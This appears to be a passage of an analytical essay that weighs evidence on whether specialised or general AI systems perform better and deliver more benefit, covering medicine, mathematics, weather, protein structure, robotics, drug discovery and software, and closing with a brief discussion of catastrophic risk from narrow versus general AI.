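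The current argument is mostly about OpenEvidence, a chatbot that answers clinical questions from the medical literature. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared it with ChatGPT-5 Thinking and with Prof. Valmed, a German system certified in the EU as a medical device. In August and September 2025, each system wrote treatment plans for 20 invented breast cancer patients, and seven specialists rated the plans without knowing which system had written each one. ChatGPT's plan ranked first in 135 of 140 ratings. Its average scores were between 4.2 and 4.4 out of 5, while the other two systems scored between 2.3 and 2.9.

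Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found instead that a specialised tool, OpenEvidence, scored higher on accuracy than three general models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026, and 149 doctors judged pairs of anonymous answers in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 25 percentage points. Claude and Gemini won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5's losses exceeded its wins by 21 points. In direct comparisons with GPT-5.5, doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate 45% of the time, less accurate 15% of the time, and about equal the rest of the time.

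A third study found the opposite. Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 better than OpenEvidence and a rival product, UpToDate Expert AI. A panel of AI models graded answers to 500 benchmark questions, and doctors graded answers to 100 real questions. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest and said the general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training. Oermann stands by the study.

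OpenEvidence also had a conflict of interest in the study it won. It supplied the questions and ran the survey, which it emailed to 12,000 doctors. About 1% finished it. Feng and colleagues are not affiliated with the company, and they analysed the results without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence also won on 187 questions from HealthBench, a public benchmark, though its lead in accuracy was smaller there, at 14 points.

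Both studies could be right about the questions they used, so bias may not be needed to explain their disagreement. According to Feng and colleagues, the real questions in the NYU study came from a hospital's ChatGPT service, while theirs came from OpenEvidence, so each side did better on questions from its own users. Doctors may take different problems to each service. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical education centre, told Spichak that he looks up a drug dose in OpenEvidence but takes a tricky case to a general model.

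Longer answers also tended to do better. OpenAI's ChatGPT came first in the breast cancer study, where it wrote the most, averaging 927 words per answer to OpenEvidence's 322. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came last in the study by Feng and colleagues, where it wrote the least and gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Every system in that study did better on accuracy when its answer was the longer one. Some of the apparent medical skill in both studies may therefore be thoroughness, or the appearance of it.

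These results have little bearing on whether medicine could do without general language models, because OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed are both language models that retrieve documents before they answer. OpenEvidence's wins support Feng and colleagues' conclusion that engineering a product for one group of users improves it.

### Medical tuning and medical images

A cleaner test compares a medical model with the general model it was built from. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) did this with questions that require critical reading of biomedical articles. In most pairs, the two models scored about the same. The only statistically significant difference was that Qwen3-8B, a general model, outscored the medical model built from it.

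Google's MedGemma is a more successful case. Its developers tuned Gemma 3, a general model that anyone can download, on medical text and images. The table shows results from *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026). It covers the versions with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's much larger general model from 2025. The chest X-ray score combines missed findings and false alarms, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

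| Task | MedGemma | Gemma 3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing questions | 86.2 | 74.9 | 93.9 |
| Harder, expert-level questions | 25.7 | 15.7 | 43.1 |
| Skin conditions | 71.7 | 66.9 | 81.0 |
| Chest X-rays | 49.9 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| Tissue under a microscope | 71.6 | 42.2 | 42.7 |
| Retina scans | 75.3 | 20.3 | 27.7 |

Medical tuning improved results on every task. A larger general model scored higher than MedGemma on text and skin conditions but far lower on X-rays, tissue and retina scans. MedGemma's scores in the table are somewhat inflated, because its text scores used extra computation at answer time and the tissue and retina tests came from the same collections as some of its training images. The X-ray test came from a hospital dataset that the developers had not used, and MedGemma still led by 13 points.

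General models tend to do better than specialised ones on text in tests that include more models. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), which covers 38 models, general models consistently beat medical ones, although the medical ones did well for their size. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* reached a similar result but warns against concluding that medical tuning is useless, because the general models in such comparisons are often newer and trained on a larger scale. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma beat nearly all the general models at classifying specific disorders but trailed the best of them on open-ended tasks such as treatment planning.

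Dedicated image classifiers are much closer to what Yampolskiy meant by a domain expert. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (Florea, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 averaged 95% on practice questions for the US medical licensing exams, but answered between 52% and 64% of questions about mammograms correctly, depending on the dataset. Specialised mammography systems exceed 80%. Their scores come from other papers, which may have used different images and questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a gap of more than 15 points is hard to explain by such differences alone.

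General models are improving at reading images, though unevenly. On Japan's board examination for radiologists, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision (November 2023) scored 45%, and seeing the images didn't help it. Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) scored 70%. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then made further progress with the images, while GPT-5.1 still did not benefit significantly from them. The result for mammograms may therefore not hold for long.

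A specialised system can also outperform a general one with very little computing power. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* trained a model of only 0.1 billion parameters to sort patients' messages into one hospital's administrative categories, and it beat a general model 70 times its size. The comparison was uneven because only the small model had been given the hospital's records. That advantage explains the result, since the task was to apply the hospital's own rules, which cannot be worked out from general medical knowledge.

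### Olympiad mathematics

In 2024, the best AI results on olympiad mathematics came from specialised systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it learned by trial and error on about 80 million problems. For a hard problem, it generates variants and trains on them before trying again. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three problems, including the hardest. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, it reached silver-medal level, the first medal-level result by AI in the contest.

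A year later, OpenAI announced gold-medal performance at the 2025 olympiad with what it called "a general-purpose reasoning LLM" (large language model), as cited in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). So the specialised systems' lead in this contest lasted about a year. The comparison is not controlled, because the problems were different and the field had progressed for another year. Nobody knows what score AlphaProof's designers would have reached in 2025 with OpenAI's resources.

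The systems also differ less in specialisation than their labels suggest. AlphaProof specialises in mathematics but learned by a very general method, a combination consistent with Sutton's bitter lesson. OpenAI's model may have had a great deal of mathematical training, as general models from other developers do. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, for instance, describes training Nemotron, a general model from the chip company Nvidia, specifically for olympiad mathematics.

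Nobody needs to check AlphaProof's argument once Lean accepts the proof, an advantage that a medal doesn't measure. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* says that this completely eliminates specious reasoning, but that is true only of the formal statement, and someone must still check that it means the same as the original problem. A competent reader must check every line of a proof in ordinary prose, which for long research proofs could take more time than the system took to write them.

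### Weather and protein structure

Specialised systems have their clearest lead in weather forecasting. Systems such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather learn from decades of records to predict temperature, wind and pressure as grids of numbers. On many measures they match or beat the physics simulations that weather services run. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, states that no agent built on a language model matches these systems in numerical prediction. Such agents help after the forecast, for example by interpreting warnings or deciding which authority should respond. The finding mostly reflects a lack of general systems to compare, since few people have tried to make a chatbot predict pressure over the whole globe.

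There is no direct test of specialised against general systems on protein structure. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026) gave three general models the amino-acid sequences of 12 recently released proteins, with the models' built-in tools turned off. The models had to name pairs of amino acids that are far apart along the chain but touch when the protein folds. Between 19% and 37% of the pairs they named were correct, against 2% by chance, which is surprising for systems trained mainly on text. But the researchers did not run AlphaFold on the same proteins or otherwise compare the models with it. AlphaFold predicts the position of every part of the protein, so a list of contacts that is mostly wrong is not a substitute.

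The models' memory of the proteins could also explain the results, so the researchers asked each model whether it recognised the protein. Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to recognise the most proteins and had the lowest structure scores. The researchers note that this shows such claims are unreliable, but does not rule out that the models had seen similar proteins before.

*Calpha* (2026) reports a more serious attempt to make a general model fold proteins. Researchers in Shanghai trained Qwen, a general language model, to pass its internal representation of a protein to a specialised component that calculates the structure. They compared it with a system that gets this representation from a dedicated protein model. The general model produced structures for single proteins but scored lower on long chains. The training also damaged its other abilities. Its accuracy on 350 questions from a general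 knowledge and reasoning test fell from 77.4% to 70.3%. Goldfeder and colleagues warn about this effect, called negative transfer, and use protein folding as their example.

### Robots trained for one task or many

In robotics, "general" usually means able to do many physical tasks or control many kinds of robot, rather than able to do any intellectual task. The most careful comparison is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. The team trained models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including its own demonstrations of more than 500 tasks, and then trained separate models from scratch for single tasks such as coring an apple. It ran 1,800 trials on real robots in random order, and the people scoring the results did not know which model was in control.

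Straight after its general training, the broad model was statistically indistinguishable from the single-task models in five of eight comparisons on real robots and worse in the other three. The team later found an error in how it had prepared the training data, which may have held the broad model back. After fine-tuning on each task, the broad model beat the single-task models on average, on both familiar and new tasks. For laying a breakfast table, the broad model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations outperformed a single-task model trained on all of them. The fine-tuned model's lead also tended to widen when test conditions differed from those in training.

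Other groups find much the same order, with the specialist ahead of the untuned generalist and the fine-tuned generalist ahead of both. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), a single controller for 12 humanoid robots scored about 85% as high as controllers trained for each robot. After fine-tuning for each robot, it scored about 10% higher than those controllers. In *Being-H0.5* (2026), the specialist version performed best in most categories of real-robot tasks, with the generalist close behind.

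Pooling data from different robots does not always help, and a large model does not always do much better than a small one. In *Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026), ordinary training on pooled data lowered the average success rate on real robots by 10.8 percentage points, because movements that suit one body don't suit another. A method that gives less weight to unhelpful examples reduced the drop to 3.3 points. On the simulated hand tasks in *DexJoCo* (2026), the large pretrained model π0.5 had the highest overall success rate, but a much smaller model trained from scratch did about as well.

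However, training on many tasks at once can be more efficient. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), one training run over several tasks reached the performance of single-task experts in far fewer steps. Nearly every manipulation task involves gripping an object and moving an arm without hitting anything, and a generalist has to learn these skills only once.

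### General models that use specialised tools

Many real systems combine a general model, which interprets the request, with specialised software, which does the technical part. Testing the general model with and without the tools shows what the combination adds. *Zephyrus* (2025) did this for weather science. Language models that had only a text description of each problem answered 17% of the questions correctly. When they could write programs to examine weather data, check the results and try again, the best score was 61.2%.

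The improvement was uneven. The models did especially well at finding numbers and locations, but they were poor at writing weather reports, where the best system scored only 0.27. They all failed completely on questions about the global climate three months ahead. The test also could not separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data, because the text-only models had neither. A person could not have answered many of the questions without the data either.

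In *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026), the specialised robot controller π0.5 could make the movements its tasks required but lacked the ordinary knowledge needed to work out which object to pick up. It put an eggplant on a plate in four of five attempts when the instruction named the eggplant, but failed all five times when the instruction asked for the item that belongs in ratatouille. It moved a computer mouse in all five attempts when the instruction named it, and in none when the instruction described it as the thing that controls a cursor. Across four tasks with indirect instructions like these, π0.5 scored 0%, while Pigey, a system designed to work out what an instruction requires and direct the robot accordingly, scored 100%. Five attempts per task is a small sample, but the difference between 0 out of 20 and 20 out of 20 is too large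 to be chance.

Results like these make it difficult to determine how much each kind of system contributes. In *Zephyrus*, removing the data and tools lowers the score by 44 points. Removing the language model lowers it by all 61, because a program that analyses weather data can't read a question in English. The two losses add up to 105 points, far more than the total score, so the test does not establish what share is due to the specialised part. That share also depends on what could replace the language model. If a narrow program could turn weather questions into database queries, most of the 61 points might still be achievable under a ban on general systems, but *Zephyrus* did not test such a program.

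For weather agents, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* recommends holding the numerical forecast fixed and measuring whether the language model improves the response, for instance by getting warnings out sooner. Otherwise, people can mistake a well-organised response for a better forecast. Other fields could copy this design. In the study by Feng and colleagues, for example, all three general models could search the web, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from each model's medical knowledge and how much from its skill at searching.

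### What a fixed task leaves out

Every head-to-head test uses a task for which a specialised system exists. Suppose a hospital has 100 kinds of task and specialised software for 20 of them. If the software beats a general model on 15 of the 20, fair tests would show specialised systems winning three quarters of the time. But for the other 80 tasks, the hospital could use only the general model or its staff. Kriuk raises this problem about small, short-lived tasks, and better tests can't solve it because there is no specialised system to test.

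The systems compared also rarely use equal resources. DeepSeek-R1, a general model, scored 91.0% on the licensing questions and MedGemma scored 86.2%, but DeepSeek-R1 has about 25 times as many parameters. ChatGPT averaged 159 seconds per breast cancer plan and OpenEvidence averaged 9. A clinic that needs an answer during an appointment may prefer the faster system even if its answers are somewhat worse. A hospital can also run a small model on its own computers, which helps keep patient data private. A test that reports only accuracy therefore understates the value of a small specialised system wherever speed, cost or privacy matters.

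Test scores also don't directly measure benefits. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, says there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these clinical systems improves patients' health. If doctors would have chosen the right treatment anyway, even a large difference in the systems' ratings might not affect patients. The value of a weather forecast is easier to judge because people can compare it with the weather that followed.

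### Which fields favour which kind

The table sets the main results beside three features that might explain them. The entries in the middle columns are judgements, not measurements.

| Task | Main data | Broad knowledge needed | Clear score | Which kind leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasts | Grids of numbers | Little | Yes | Specialised |
| Protein structure | Amino-acid sequences | Little | Yes | Specialised, without a direct test |
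| Mammograms, retina scans | Medical images | Little | Yes | Specialised |
| One hospital's messages | Local text | Little | Yes | Specialised |
| Single robot tasks | Movements | Little | Yes | Fine-tuned generalist |
| Indirect robot instructions | Text and movements | Much | Yes | Systems that add broad knowledge |
| Olympiad mathematics | Text and symbols | Some | Yes | General, from 2025 |
| Medical exam questions | Text | Much | Yes | General |
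| Doctors' own questions | Text | Much | No | Disputed |

Developers can train both specialised and general systems against a clear score. Specialised systems need one, and it helped AlphaProof practise on millions of problems without a teacher. In mathematics, developers now train general models against the same score. A clear score seems to lead to rapid progress in whichever system developers put the most effort into.

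The form of the data is a better guide to which kind of system leads. Specialised systems do best where the data look least like the text and everyday pictures that general models learn from. This might explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro beat MedGemma on skin conditions but lost badly on retina scans, since photographs of skin are presumably far more common on the internet. Sellergren and colleagues did not test that explanation. If it is right, the specialised systems' lead depends partly on what developers chose to train general models on, and they could reduce it by adding more scans. *Calpha* suggests that doing so may weaken some of a general model's other abilities.

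General systems have the most consistent advantage on tasks that need background knowledge. π0.5 lacked such knowledge when presented with the eggplant, and the same gap probably explains much of the lead that general systems have on expert medical questions. The exception is knowledge that only one organisation has, such as a hospital's rules for sorting its messages. In these cases, a small model with the right records can beat a large one without them.

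Protein folding, Yampolskiy's favourite example, has all the features of tasks where specialised systems lead. It has a huge amount of suitable data and a right answer, and it requires little knowledge of anything else. Weather forecasting is another task where specialised systems lead. But much paid work consists of reading, writing and deciding what an unclear request means, and on the evidence so far, general models do better at these tasks.

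Robotics is harder to classify because its best specialised systems were first trained as general ones. A rule that stopped developers from training those general systems would also make the specialised ones worse. A rule against general systems would have this effect if it treated 500 tasks for a robot arm as 500 domains, but not if it treated them as one.

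## What specialised and general systems have delivered in use

For a system in use, it matters whether anyone has measured its benefit or only projected it, how much of the underlying problem it solved, and whether the other kind of system, specialised or general, could have done the same work.

### AlphaFold and the research that followed

Before AlphaFold, finding the structure of one protein took months or years of laboratory work and could cost $100,000 or more. Researchers had published about 130,000 distinct structures since the 1970s. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and its free database now holds about 200 million predictions. What scientists did differently once they had these predictions is a better measure of their value than the $20 trillion that 200 million structures would have cost at $100,000 each, because nobody would have paid for most of them.

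Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, studied about 570,000 well-documented proteins, of which only 8% already had a structure from experiments. AlphaFold added little for those, so they serve as a comparison group for the rest. Hill and Stein estimate that after 2021, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to the comparison group. Part of this measured effect is a change in which proteins scientists study, so it does not mean that biology as a whole sped up by that much.

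Hill and Stein find that the number of new experimental structures hardly changed, and that structural biologists use the predictions as starting templates for their own work. They add that continuing these expensive experiments may be inefficient, since tenured experts may prefer the work they were trained to do.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. The figure comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, which had DeepMind's support but kept control of the method. It is compatible with a flat total if the most productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold first, and Hill and Stein cite research suggesting that they did. In that case, part of the 40% reflects who uses AlphaFold rather than its effect on their work.

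The medical effects are much weaker so far. Hill and Stein looked for an increase in early tests of potential drugs against proteins with newly predicted shapes and found none in three years, though their data are noisy and leave out tests that companies keep private. The Innovation Growth Lab calls the effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research "moderate and mixed". AlphaFold nearly solved the prediction of single proteins' shapes, which no general model can yet do on its own, but the shape was only one of the things scientists lacked.

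### Weather forecasts and driverless cars

In February 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, an intergovernmental body that supplies many national weather services, began running a machine-learning model called AIFS operationally alongside its physics simulation. The centre reported that AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

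Forecasters can check this accuracy every day, but its value to the public is harder to measure. In the summer of 2025, India's government sent machine-learning forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, but that number does not show how many planted at a better time and harvested more. The new models also replace only one stage of forecasting. AIFS learned from records of past weather that physics models had helped to reconstruct, and each run starts from the older system's estimate of the current atmosphere, based on satellite and ground observations. General systems have no operational record in this kind of forecasting.

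Kusano and colleagues, who work for the robotaxi company Waymo, found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death over their first 56.7 million miles without a human driver than human crash rates in the same cities would predict. They also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, 2025).

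These are measured results, but nobody randomly assigned trips to robots and people, and the human figures require adjustments for road type and for crashes that drivers never report. The record was also too short to establish a death rate. In the United States, about 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one death over Waymo's 56.7 million miles, which is about 0.002% of what Americans drive in a year. Multiplying Waymo's reduction by the country's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths gives a very large benefit, but this projection assumes the cars would do as well in snow, on country roads and in cities that Waymo has not mapped.

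A dedicated driving system achieved this, and no chatbot has a comparable record in traffic. Driving is probably Yampolskiy's best example after protein folding, because it is a large social problem that a specialised agent can take on whole.

### A randomised trial of breast cancer screening

The strongest evidence for any system in use comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the usual practice. In the other group, a commercial AI system scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one.

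The AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The rate of false positives did not rise. The final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), examines whether the new method misses dangerous tumours by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next one, or within two years. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it.

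Many headlines overstated this as a 12% cut in interval cancers. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 cases against 93. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap of 11 or more in either direction about four times in ten. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support is no worse than two radiologists, and it did. The reported falls of 27% in the more aggressive types and 21% in large tumours rest on even fewer cases.

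The 29% rise in detection, from about 5.0 to 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, amounts to around 75 extra cancers. Interval cancers fell by only about 11, so most of the extra tumours would probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and measuring any effect on deaths will take years.

The AI system saves radiologists a large and well-measured amount of time, which is useful to any country short of radiologists. It does one narrow job, and general models still score well below dedicated ones on mammograms. But it solved only the problem of sorting scans, and a radiologist still reads every one.

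### From a molecule to a medicine

Advocates of specialised systems mention cures more than any other benefit, and drug trials show how much progress those systems have made. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) counted the molecules that AI-focused companies had taken through trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 had succeeded, compared with a usual rate of roughly half. Of the ten that had finished phase 2, which looks for signs that a drug works, four had succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. With only ten cases, the true phase 2 success rate could be from about 12% to 74%.

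Suppose that half of ordinary candidates pass phase 1, 40% of those pass phase 2 and 60% of those pass phase 3. Out of 100 candidates, 12 become medicines. If AI raises the phase 1 pass rate to 88% and changes nothing else, 21 become medicines. That would be a very valuable improvement, but each medicine would still take as long to test.

Rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, took longer to test than to design. The company Insilico Medicine used specialised AI to choose the protein to attack and to design the molecule, and says this took about 18 months. Results from the randomised phase 2a trial, which had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, came out more than four years later, in 2025. On average, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This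 is real evidence from a controlled trial, but the groups were very small, the main purpose was to test safety, and 12 weeks is a short time in a disease that usually kills over several years.

| Step | What AI contributes | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Ranks proteins and predicts their shapes | Showing that the protein causes the disease |
| Designing a molecule | Proposes and ranks designs | Making and testing them |
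| Safety tests in animals | Predicts some toxic effects | Waiting for harm to appear |
| Trials in people | Helps to find suitable patients | Treating patients and following them |
| Approval and manufacture | Drafts documents | Regulators' review and building production |

No current AI system shortens the waiting in the third and fourth rows. If a drug is meant to prevent cancer from returning within five years, the trial has to follow patients for five years, whichever kind of AI designed it. AI could shorten such a trial only if regulators accepted an early measurement or a prediction in place of the outcome, and they would need strong evidence that the substitute was reliable.

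General systems have started to take over some of the work in the second row. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes asking Claude to design small proteins that attach to 15 target proteins. Two outside firms made and tested 1,320 designs, and 354 attached, covering 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was 27%, compared with a typical 10% to 15%, though this is not a controlled comparison because typical campaigns have different targets and budgets. None of Claude's 90 designs for one difficult bacterial protein worked.

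Claude designed the proteins by running specialised design and folding programs that anyone can download, with up to 12,500 hours of processor time for them in each main run. It replaced the human expert who normally spends days or weeks operating those programs. An expert using the same programs could therefore have done the work more slowly, but Claude probably could not have done it without them. Anthropic also says that attaching to a target is only the first step towards a drug, and that many delays in drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with science.

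The same report gives a small example of such a delay. Claude analysed a chemical sample in under 25 minutes, while the contract laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. But the laboratory's staff spend only about two minutes working on each spectrum of the main type, and the rest of the time is largely waiting, so shortening the queue might have saved as much time as using a better analyst.

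### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics is a good place for a general system to show quick results because, unlike medicine, it doesn't require waiting for patient outcomes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that they include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question in theoretical computer science. They also include a claimed answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. If even a few of the major claims are correct, the results go far beyond the olympiad problems on which general and specialised systems have competed.

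Most of the checking is still to come. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error undermined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the batch, which is a minimum for the share with problems because it counts only those found within a day.

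About 42% of the main results have a computer-checked version in Lean, a figure that was unchanged in late November according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, and worries mainly about the unchecked majority. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out that even a Lean proof does not establish that a result is new or important.

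Someone has to read the manuscripts to judge that, which is slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one was formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). At a week per manuscript, which may be optimistic for the hard ones, one expert would need about 14 working years to read the whole batch. Some of the writing makes the job harder. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him, but Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release marked the start of a new era for mathematics.

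OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If each of the 372 groups corresponds to one problem, they amount to roughly 9% of the total. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of failures as well. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell which kinds of problem the model is good at, or how likely an unverified proof is to be right.

It is unclear whether a specialised system could have done this. AlphaProof and its successors would need somebody to translate each problem into Lean, and much modern research is not yet available in that form. OpenAI has not named its model, and may have trained it heavily on mathematics. The release is good evidence that AI can now contribute to research mathematics, but weaker evidence that this requires a general system.

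### A disputed enzyme

In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026), Anthropic announced a biological discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours looking for unusual examples of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They collected 3,500 and narrowed them down to 20. One agent found a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria.

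This search arguably needed a general system. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen beforehand, so they miss sequences that are unusual in ways nobody expected. Human experts notice such sequences but cannot read billions of them. Once someone knows that the repeats matter, though, a simple program can find more of them.

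Nobody has shown what the enzyme does, and the work had not passed peer review, so its practical value is still a distant projection. Days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had just finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. He had put drafts and analyses into his private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists contributed more prior knowledge and direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, likewise notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

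Who is right about the leak hardly matters for judging the benefit. If Mestre had already found the system, the world would have learned of it anyway, and Claude at most made that happen sooner. But Mestre also used Claude extensively in his doctoral research, so we cannot tell from his case what biologists would have found without general systems.

A second project raises the same difficulty. Anthropic's researchers used Claude to look for bacterial and viral versions of vaults, hollow particles of unknown function that occur by the thousand in human cells. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026) reports that the team tested 44 genes in the laboratory and that seven produced vault-like particles. Anthropic says that Claude helped cut the time needed to purify the particles from three days to 90 minutes, but admits that some of its ideas led to useless experiments.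 Mestre again said that the work overlapped with his own, and Anthropic denied that his work had influenced its analyses.

Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and recently joined the project as an adviser, called the result very exciting. But he said it was hard to tell how much of the credit belongs to Claude and how much to the company's money, according to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026). No one has run an experiment to separate the two by giving several teams the same budget but only some of them Claude.

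### More code than products

General systems have the most users in software, where the gap between activity and results is also easiest to see. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match (described in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, 2026).

Amdahl's law offers one explanation. If AI makes coding 2.8 times faster but speeds up nothing else, output rises by 30% when coding is about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest would include deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing what users report. Alternatively, programmers may be writing longer code for the same features, or starting projects that they later abandon. The flat downloads suggest that demand for new software is also limited.

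Programmers' own impressions are a poor guide to how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with the tools, but afterwards believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The speed result is now out of date because the tools have improved a lot. METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested that the same developers had become faster with AI, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Many developers had also started withholding tasks they did not want to do without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

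A program trained only to complete lines of code could supply some of these gains. It would be much less useful for turning a customer's vague complaint into a change to the right file, a task where a general model's knowledge of language and the world matters.

### Unequal records

The benefits of specialised systems are better documented, but those systems have also been in use for longer. AlphaFold 2 had been public for nearly five years when Hill and Stein reported its effect on research, and a study two months after its release would have found almost no effect. The mathematics manuscripts and the enzyme date from the autumn of 2026, and their value may rise or fall as people check them and build on them.

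Developers of both specialised and general systems choose which successes to announce. Waymo employees wrote the paper on the company's crashes, Insilico reported on its own drug, and Anthropic and OpenAI selected the discoveries they published. MASAI is unusual because a university led the trial and the researchers had to report the result whatever it was. Only MASAI, the rentosertib trial and METR's first experiment used random assignment with a working control group, and of these, only METR's tested a general system.

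## Catastrophic risks from specialised systems compared with general ones

The break-even formula assumed that specialised systems add no risk of catastrophe. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) come close to the same assumption. They rate the failures of narrow AI as moderate, but say that one failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. They conclude that cybersecurity can aim to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety must aim for none, which they consider unachievable.

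Their evidence is a timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016. Many are mild, such as the phone assistant that was told "call me an ambulance" and began calling its user Ambulance. But a robot that handled car parts killed a man in 2015, and a self-driving car had a deadly accident in 2016. Two other failures could have done much wider harm. In 1983 a warning system raised a false nuclear alarm, which the Soviet officer on duty judged to be false. In 2010 trading software caused what the paper calls a trillion-dollar crash, though share prices recovered most of their losses the same day. Neither system was general. How bad each failure could become depended on what the software was connected to and whether a person reviewed its output before it took effect.

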